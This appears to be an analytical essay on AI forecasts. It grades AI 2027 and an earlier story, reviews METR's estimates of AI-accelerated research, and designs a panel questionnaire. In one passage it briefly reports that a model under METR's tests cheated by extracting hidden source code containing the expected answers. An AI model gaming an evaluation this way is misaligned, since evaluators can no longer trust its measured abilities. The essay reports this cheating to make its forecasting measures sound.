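| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

(The post's own total row has 8 and 6 in the middle columns, which leaves out two predictions.) The share of correct predictions fell each year. That is expected in a story where later events depend on earlier ones, but with so few predictions the fall could be chance.

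The grader spent about an hour and relied mainly on intuition, with an occasional web search. The grader changed several of the first scores after Lifland looked at them. An outside grader with a different sense of "partly correct" could easily get different totals. A bigger problem is that there is no baseline for the 54% score. A story could score 90% by predicting that chatbots would improve and companies would spend more on them. Judging whether 54% is good would require knowing how likely each event seemed in 2021 to informed people who disagreed with Kokotajlo, and nobody recorded that.

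### *AI 2027* after a year and a half

For *AI 2027*, the authors did their own grading. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculated a "pace of progress" for each measure, where 1 means that reality kept up with the story and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. The parts varied a great deal:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the story had the best score going from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The real score reached 74.5%, so AI made 2.5 of the 13 points of progress.
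- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, and the story had said $18 billion.
- A $500 billion valuation for the leading company came in October 2025 instead of June.
- The story's leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real lead at zero to two months. One reader asked how they could grade this without saying which company was in the lead.
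- The length of coding task that AI could complete was either on pace (1.04) or a third behind (0.66), depending on which of two curves one used. The curve the authors had published with the story contained an error.

The story also has qualitative predictions, and the authors judged most of them to be on pace. One was that companies would train models to follow a written specification, which the authors admitted was already true when they published.

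#### How the total depends on the average

Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power, which had grown roughly as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo therefore averaged within each category first, so that computing power would count only once, and got 58–66%. Without this grouping, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%.

The choice of average matters because the authors use the pace to forecast. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication in April 2025. At 65% of that pace, the same events would happen 32 to 49 months after publication, between December 2027 and May 2029. Superintelligence would arrive in November 2029 at 58% and in June 2028 at 84%, so the choice of average alone moves the date by 17 months. The authors then moved their forecast window later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because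 they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

Critics thought even 65% was generous. Second Thoughts objected that it mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in the real world, and pointed to the much lower figure for the speed-up of AI research. Part of that shortfall came from the starting estimate. The scenario was published before METR found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed down experienced programmers, and the AI Futures Project later lowered its estimate of the speed-up in that period. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original one for early 2025, so the research measure showed little progress against the scenario even though AI had become more useful during the year.

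Grades for *AI 2027* rose during 2026. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that progress looked more like 75% of the pace it predicted. In October, Todd called it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, citing an overall pace of 70–90%. The scenario has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

### METR's estimate of AI-driven acceleration

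In November 2026, the story began to look too cautious on the measure where it had previously looked worst. METR staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic that autumn, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

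Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. The table applies the 80% share to the extra speed in each case.

| Analysis | Overall pace | Pace from AI's contribution alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result | 1.1 | 1.08 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 | 1.32 |
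| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.72 |
| Highest result | 2.9 | 2.52 |

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, on which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect fast progress anyway. The estimate supports the fast view in the dispute about AI research, but less strongly than a similar result on open-ended research would.

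METR's other attempts to measure the same thing had problems. In its May 2026 survey, the median estimates were that AI increased the value of people's work by 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times, but METR gave reasons to doubt estimates that large. An experiment METR described in February gave an unreliable signal, mainly because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which put off others.

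Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall AI progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's guess to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve. The same company could therefore truthfully report a speed-up of 2, 3 or 10, depending on whether it measures overall progress, algorithms or labour.

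#### The authors' reaction

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, all of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

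The new result counts against their previous forecast. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%, which gives a logarithmic penalty of at least 3.2. Someone with the slow view who had said 1% would have done worse, but the ratio of the two probabilities is at most 4 to 1. That comparison also depends on accepting METR's main estimate, because at the 1.4 figure for all developers the speed-up did not reach 1.7.

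The AI Futures Project's forecasts had already moved several times. In December 2025 the group moved its forecast for full automation of coding later by years, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Good forecasters revise their views on new evidence, but swings this large suggest that the evidence on research speed-up is still too noisy to rely on heavily.

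### What one accurate story can show

*AI 2027* is already useful evidence against the claim that its near-term picture was absurd, but much weaker evidence that writing stories produces good forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland know the field well and might have forecast as well with a plain list of numbers. No similar group wrote such a list under the same conditions for comparison.

Accurate stories also attract more attention than inaccurate ones. If 50 people had each written a story about AI in 2021, and each story had a 2% chance of matching events this well by luck, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Luck is a less convincing explanation now that Kokotajlo has written two fairly accurate stories, though the second covers some of the same trends as the first.

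The predictions that have come true so far are also the easier ones. Up to 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends trends in revenue, computing power and coding. In 2027 it describes AI taking over its own development and, by the end of the year, a choice between completely different futures. Being right about revenue for two years would not show that the scenario is right about what comes after.

The forecasters make a more modest claim for their method. They write a detailed trajectory, wait, measure how fast events are following it, and shift the remaining dates to match. This gives them a reason to notice when they are wrong, and it has produced public grades that few others have matched. But the method assumes that the order of events is right and only the speed is in doubt. If AI companies never automate research, the later dates will be wrong at any speed.

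### Scenarios joined to question clusters

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock 2021), first published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, proposed combining scenarios with probabilities. Planners would write several plausible futures, then find a set of short-term questions for each whose answers would together show whether that future was coming about. Forecasters would answer the questions and be scored as the questions resolved. The scenarios supply questions that people might not otherwise think to ask, and the scores limit how much a good story can sway forecasters.

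A cluster of questions can also show how a panel weighs two scenarios without asking about them directly. Suppose AI takes over most AI research in one scenario, and slow experiments hold research back in the other. People who hold the first view agree to the probabilities in the second column, and people who hold the other view agree to those in the third. The panel forecasts the same events. All the numbers are invented.

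| By the end of 2028 | Takeover | Held back | Panel | Implied weight on takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside evaluator estimates that AI makes overall progress at a leading company at least three times as fast | 70% | 15% | 37% | 40% |
| Expert reviewers accept most of the papers that AI agents write on month-long projects | 80% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| A leading company halves its human research staff | 40% | 5% | 12% | 20% |

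The implied weight is the one that makes the mixture of the two views match the panel's forecast. For the first event it is 0.4, since 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 15% = 37%. The third event gives a lower weight than the others, which suggests that panel members don't think a takeover would lead companies to dismiss researchers that quickly. The organiser can ask them why, and if they have a good reason, holders of the takeover view may want to revise their 40% before signing. The weights also assume that the two scenarios cover all the possibilities, so a large spread between the weights can mean that a third scenario is missing.

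Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tried a related approach on Foretell, a forecasting website it launched in 2020. It broke broad policy questions into trends that a crowd could forecast. This showed that the method is workable, but no published experiment appears to have compared a panel that used scenarios and clusters with one that answered the same questions without them.

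Such a test would need 784 people to detect an effect as large as the one in the tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied, where scenario training and no training differed by about 0.2 standard deviations. The usual formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.2² = 392 people in each group. LEAP has too few experts for that, but its 1,400 members of the public would be enough if each answered as many questions as the tournament's volunteers. With only six questions each, individual scores would be much noisier and the test would need more people. The organiser would give half the participants the scenarios before the questions, then compare the two groups' accuracy, how often the truth fell within their ranges, and whether their probabilities for rival futures still added up to 100%.

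## A worked questionnaire for one panel

The questionnaire below is for a panel of 200 people that opens in February 2027. It compares three views:

- On the takeoff view, AI's capabilities grow fast and soon transform the economy. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors are its best-known holders.
- On the diffusion view, capabilities grow fast but institutions take decades to absorb them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan come closest to it.
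- On the gradual view, capabilities themselves grow more slowly than recent trends suggest. A natural person to approach is the writer Ramez Naam. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the popular forecasts.

The organiser recruits 60 holders of each view and 20 people who hold none of them. A month before the survey, each person states on an entry form which view is closest to their own.

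### The five questions

> Give a probability for each event. Three judges, accepted by holders of all three views, will settle any case the rules leave open. "Void" means the organiser cancels the question.
>
> **1. Software tasks.** In May 2026, the best AI model in METR's tests had an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 3.1 hours. Will a publicly available model reach 40 hours by December 31, 2027?
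> - METR's own point estimate counts if METR publishes it by March 31, 2028. A run in which METR detects cheating counts as a failure.
> - The question is about METR's test tasks, not about work inside companies.
> - Void if METR stops publishing the measure or describes its estimates near 40 hours as unreliable.
>
> **2. The speed of AI research.** In November 2026, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Will an independent evaluator find that a leading company's progress over at least six months of 2027 was at least three times as fast as in that earlier period, and that AI's contribution to research caused at least half of the increase?
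> - "Progress" means growth in scores on a broad index of AI ability, not how much faster employees work.
> - The evaluator must have seen the company's internal data and must publish a central estimate by June 30, 2028. Employees' estimates of their own speed do not count.
> - Void if no evaluator publishes an estimate for 2027.
>
> **3. Productivity.** In 2025, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by just over 2%. Will it grow by at least 3% in 2028?
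> - The annual average for 2028 counts, from the first Bureau of Labor Statistics release that gives it.
>
> **4. Growth.** The American economy grew by about 2.4% a year in the five years before 2025. Will inflation-adjusted GDP be at least 3.5% higher in 2029 than in 2028, (a) if question 1 resolves yes, and (b) if it resolves no?
> - The Bureau of Economic Analysis's first estimate counts. The organiser will score only the part whose condition comes true. Void if question 1 is void.
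>
> **5. AI at the end of 2030.** Divide 100% among these four outcomes.
> - A. AI can do office projects that take a professional a month, and employment in the two occupations below is at least 20% lower in 2030 than in 2026.
> - B. AI can do these projects, but employment has not fallen that far.
> - C. AI can do office projects that take a professional a week, but not a month.
> - D. AI cannot do office projects that take a professional a week.
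>
> "Can do" means that AI meets a professional's standard on at least four projects in five, without help and for no more than a professional's pay. The judges will decide this by majority vote in January 2031, using published tests. The occupations are customer service representatives and bookkeeping clerks, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual averages count.

### Where each indicator stands

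The 3.1-hour figure comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which added the preview of Anthropic's Mythos in May with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR has since released a new version of the test, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version includes far longer tasks. The organiser should print the newest 80% figure available from METR on the day the survey opens.

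The 40-hour threshold lies between the projections from two trends. If the figure doubles every four months, as METR's earlier chart showed, 3.1 hours in May 2026 becomes about 95 hours by the end of 2027. If it doubles about every seven months, roughly the pace from 2019 to 2025, it becomes about 22 hours. The level is less certain than the pace. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times moved by less than 10% under every analysis tried, while a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could raise or lower the level by a factor of 2.3. The criteria therefore specify METR's method, and forecasters have to allow for its errors. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives some support for extrapolating by doublings. Above 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rose at a fairly steady rate with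 each doubling, although going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Without the rule on cheating, one model can have several scores. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated its cheating, which included extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The line about company work is meant to keep panelists from confusing METR's figure with the length of tasks in real work. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, task lengths estimated from benchmarks are 33 times those seen in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those in Google's. At those ratios, a 40-hour result would correspond to about one hour of real work. A panelist thinking of real work might therefore answer 0% while expecting METR's figure to pass 100 hours.

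The organiser can model the research-speed question on a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than extra computing power. Question 2 uses a factor of three because METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up today were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so a threshold of two might already have been crossed.

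Employees' own estimates can't settle it. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents looking back to March 2025 thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. An experiment from about that time found that AI made experienced developers 19% slower, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The survey and the experiment covered different people and used different measures, but the gap is too large to ignore. The later experiment suggested a speed-up, with returning developers taking 18% less time and new recruits 4% less, but METR's confidence intervals for both groups included no change.

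A company may also refuse access, which would void the question. An organiser with enough funding could instead repeat the experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR gave participants eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the group with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But the experiment did not compare either model with working without AI. It would also separate the views less well than question 2, because people who hold the diffusion view already expect fast progress on tasks whose results a computer can check automatically.

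A question about productivity must specify which release counts, because the figures can differ between releases. Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, a trade paper's summary of the official figures, reports that productivity rose at an annual rate of 2.8% in the last quarter of 2025. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, a summary of another release, reports 1.8% for the same quarter. The annual averages for 2025 differ less, at 2.2% in one and 2.1% in the other, so question 3 uses annual averages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts productivity growth over the current business cycle at 2.2% a year.

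Question 4 has no current value because nobody has yet observed growth after its condition was met. The nearest comparison comes from the survey of economic effects, in which the median economist expected growth of 3.3% a year in the late 2020s if AI progress was rapid.

On question 5, option D probably describes late 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

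### Probabilities under each view

The probabilities in this table are illustrative except those in the last row, which Lifland and colleagues stated in November 2026. The expected information uses the formula given earlier, with a weight of one third on each view. A question whose answer showed for certain which of the three views was right would provide 1.58 bits.

| Event | Takeoff | Diffusion | Gradual | Expected information (bits) |
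|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 40-hour software tasks | 85% | 75% | 25% | 0.22 |
| 2. Threefold research pace | 55% | 20% | 5% | 0.17 |
| 3. Productivity up 3% in 2028 | 40% | 20% | 15% | 0.04 |
| 4a. Growth of 3.5%, if question 1 is yes | 50% | 10% | 15% | 0.08 |
| 4b. Growth of 3.5%, if question 1 is no | 15% | 8% | 8% | Under 0.01 |
| 5. Options A / B / C / D | 55 / 25 / 10 / 10% | 5 / 40 / 30 / 25% | 5 / 10 / 30 / 55% | 0.34 |
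| AI can do all white-collar work before 2028 | 35–65% (stated) | None stated | None stated | |

The stated range limits the other takeoff figures. People with the takeoff view who give AI a 35–65% chance of doing all white-collar work before 2028 can hardly give it a lower chance of doing month-long office projects by the end of 2030. The table gives options A and B a combined 80%.

The figure for question 2 assumes that an evaluator publishes an estimate. If there is a 30% chance that none does, the figure falls to 0.12 bits. The figure for 4a already allows for the 38% chance that question 1 resolves no, and it counts only the information that growth adds once the answer to question 1 is known. Part 4b adds almost nothing, but without it the organiser couldn't tell how much of a person's growth forecast depends on AI.

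Question 1 has the second-highest total, but it is mainly useful for testing the gradual view. It provides only 0.01 bits for separating the takeoff view from the diffusion view, compared with 0.25 for question 5, 0.12 for question 4a and 0.10 for question 2.

### Repairing the productivity question

The productivity question is the weakest of the five, apart from 4b. A single year is noisy, so even someone who expects nothing from AI might give 3% growth a 15% chance. In 2028 the takeoff view's economic effects may also have barely begun. Dropping the question would leave question 4 as the only purely economic measure, and question 4a may never be scored. The organiser could replace it with this:

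> **3. Productivity.** Will output per hour in American businesses outside farming grow by an average of at least 3.5% a year over 2028, 2029 and 2030?
> - The answer will be based on the annual averages in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first release covering all of 2030.

One good year isn't enough for a yes, so holders of the diffusion and gradual views might lower their probabilities to 10% and 5%. Holders of the takeoff view might raise theirs to 50%, because two more years give AI time to affect output. The expected information rises from 0.04 to 0.17 bits, and from 0.03 to 0.15 bits for the takeoff and diffusion views alone. However, the panel has to wait until early 2031 for the answer instead of early 2029.

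### Wordings, order and rounds

Questions 2 and 5 each get a split-sample test. Half of each camp, chosen at random, sees question 2 as printed. The other half sees a version in which a leading company "made at least as much progress in four months as it made in a typical year" of the earlier period. The two wordings are equivalent, but "three times as fast" is easier to mistake for a speed-up in researchers' own work. For question 5, half of each camp sees the options in the order D to A. The organiser assigns the two tests separately, so each combination reaches about a quarter of each camp.

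If answers vary as widely as those in AI Impacts' surveys, a panel with 60 people in each camp can reliably detect a gap of at least 13 points between two camps. It can reliably detect a change in that gap between wordings only if the change is at least 26 points. Smaller effects, such as the few points that splitting option D in two might add to its share, aren't worth testing with this panel.

Everyone answers the questions in numerical order. Panellists forecast productivity before they make the conditional forecast, so that imagining capable AI doesn't raise their first estimate. The scenario question comes last because option A is the most vivid text in the survey and might affect answers to any questions after it. The organiser prints one current figure with each question but no trend chart, since the economists' survey gave some reason to suspect that charts of past data lower forecasts.

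In the first round, which lasts three weeks, members answer privately and give a reason for each answer. For each question, the organiser then chooses two reasons for a high answer and two for a low one, and edits them to equal length. In the second round, two weeks later, 40 people in each camp read these reasons, without any numbers, and answer again. The other 20 answer again without reading anything. Nobody sees the group's forecasts until the second round closes.

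### The analysis, fixed before the first answer

The organiser publishes these rules in January 2027:

1. Three named holders of each view sign probabilities to replace the illustrative ones. The organiser scores the views by these signed figures.
2. First-round answers are the main data. The organiser reports the median and middle half for each camp, never for the whole panel alone.
3. The organiser checks every pair of views whose signed probabilities differ by at least 20 points. The camps' average answers must differ in the same direction by at least 13 points, and the gap must not change by 26 points or more between wordings. On question 5, this applies to each option. A question that fails gets no score.
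4. If questions 2 and 5 both fail, the whole instrument has failed, because nothing else can separate the takeoff and diffusion views before 2030.
5. When a question resolves, the organiser multiplies each view's weight by the probability that its holders gave to the answer. The calculation starts from equal weights and is repeated with 60% on each view in turn.
6. Questions 1 and 2 both depend on the pace of AI, and questions 3 and 4 both depend on economic growth. Within each pair, the organiser raises the product of the two probabilities to the power ⅔. This treats two questions with a correlation of 0.5 as worth 1.33 independent ones.
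7. The organiser publishes separate tallies for capabilities (questions 1 and 2) and effects (questions 3 and 4). A fourth entry, which gives every yes-or-no event 50% and every option in question 5 25%, shows whether all three views did badly.

The signatories should leave room for surprises. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra (2026) describes a similar underestimate of task length in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest task AI could complete with 50% success by the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for one model, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

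### Three invented results

Suppose that by summer 2028 METR has measured 60-hour tasks, so question 1 resolves yes, and an evaluator has put the research pace at 2.2, so question 2 resolves no. Starting from equal weights, the takeoff view ends at 32%, the diffusion view at 44% and the gradual view at 24%. Together, the answers are only weak evidence against the takeoff view. A reader who began with 60% on it should end at 59%, because the long tasks count in its favour almost as much as the missing speed-up counts against it. The answers give no evidence yet about economic effects.

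In another invented world, every question has resolved by spring 2031. AI completed 40-hour tasks, and an evaluator found a threefold research pace. Productivity and GDP grew by less than the thresholds, and the judges and the employment figures supported option B. The diffusion view has 60% of the weight, the takeoff view 37% and the gradual view 3%. The diffusion view also beats the flat fourth entry by about 2.5 to 1. Its lead comes entirely from the economic questions and option B. On the capability questions alone, the takeoff view leads by 64% to 30%, because the diffusion view's signatories had given the threefold pace only a 20% chance. The takeoff view's predictions were better on AI research, and the diffusion view's were better on the economy up to 2030. But the gradual view did as well as the diffusion view on growth, so the economic result doesn't show that the diffusion view's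 explanation was right.

The failure shows up in March 2027, before anything has resolved. On question 5, the camps' averages are within ten points of each other on every option, and everyone favours whichever option came first. On question 2, the average answers are:

| Wording | Takeoff camp | Diffusion camp | Gradual camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least three times as fast" | 55% | 20% | 10% |
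| "As much progress in four months as in a typical year" | 27% | 24% | 15% |

The gap between the takeoff and diffusion camps falls 32 points under the second wording, from 35 to 3, so question 2 also fails, and so does the whole questionnaire. The organiser should not keep the first wording just because it shows the expected disagreement, since some of the takeoff camp may have been thinking of researchers' own speed, which Anthropic's staff already put at about 12 times normal. The organiser should interview a few people from each camp, rewrite both questions and test them on new people. If an evaluator reports a threefold pace in 2028, the takeoff view gets no credit from this panel's answers, because the half of its camp that read the second wording thought that pace about as unlikely as its opponents did.
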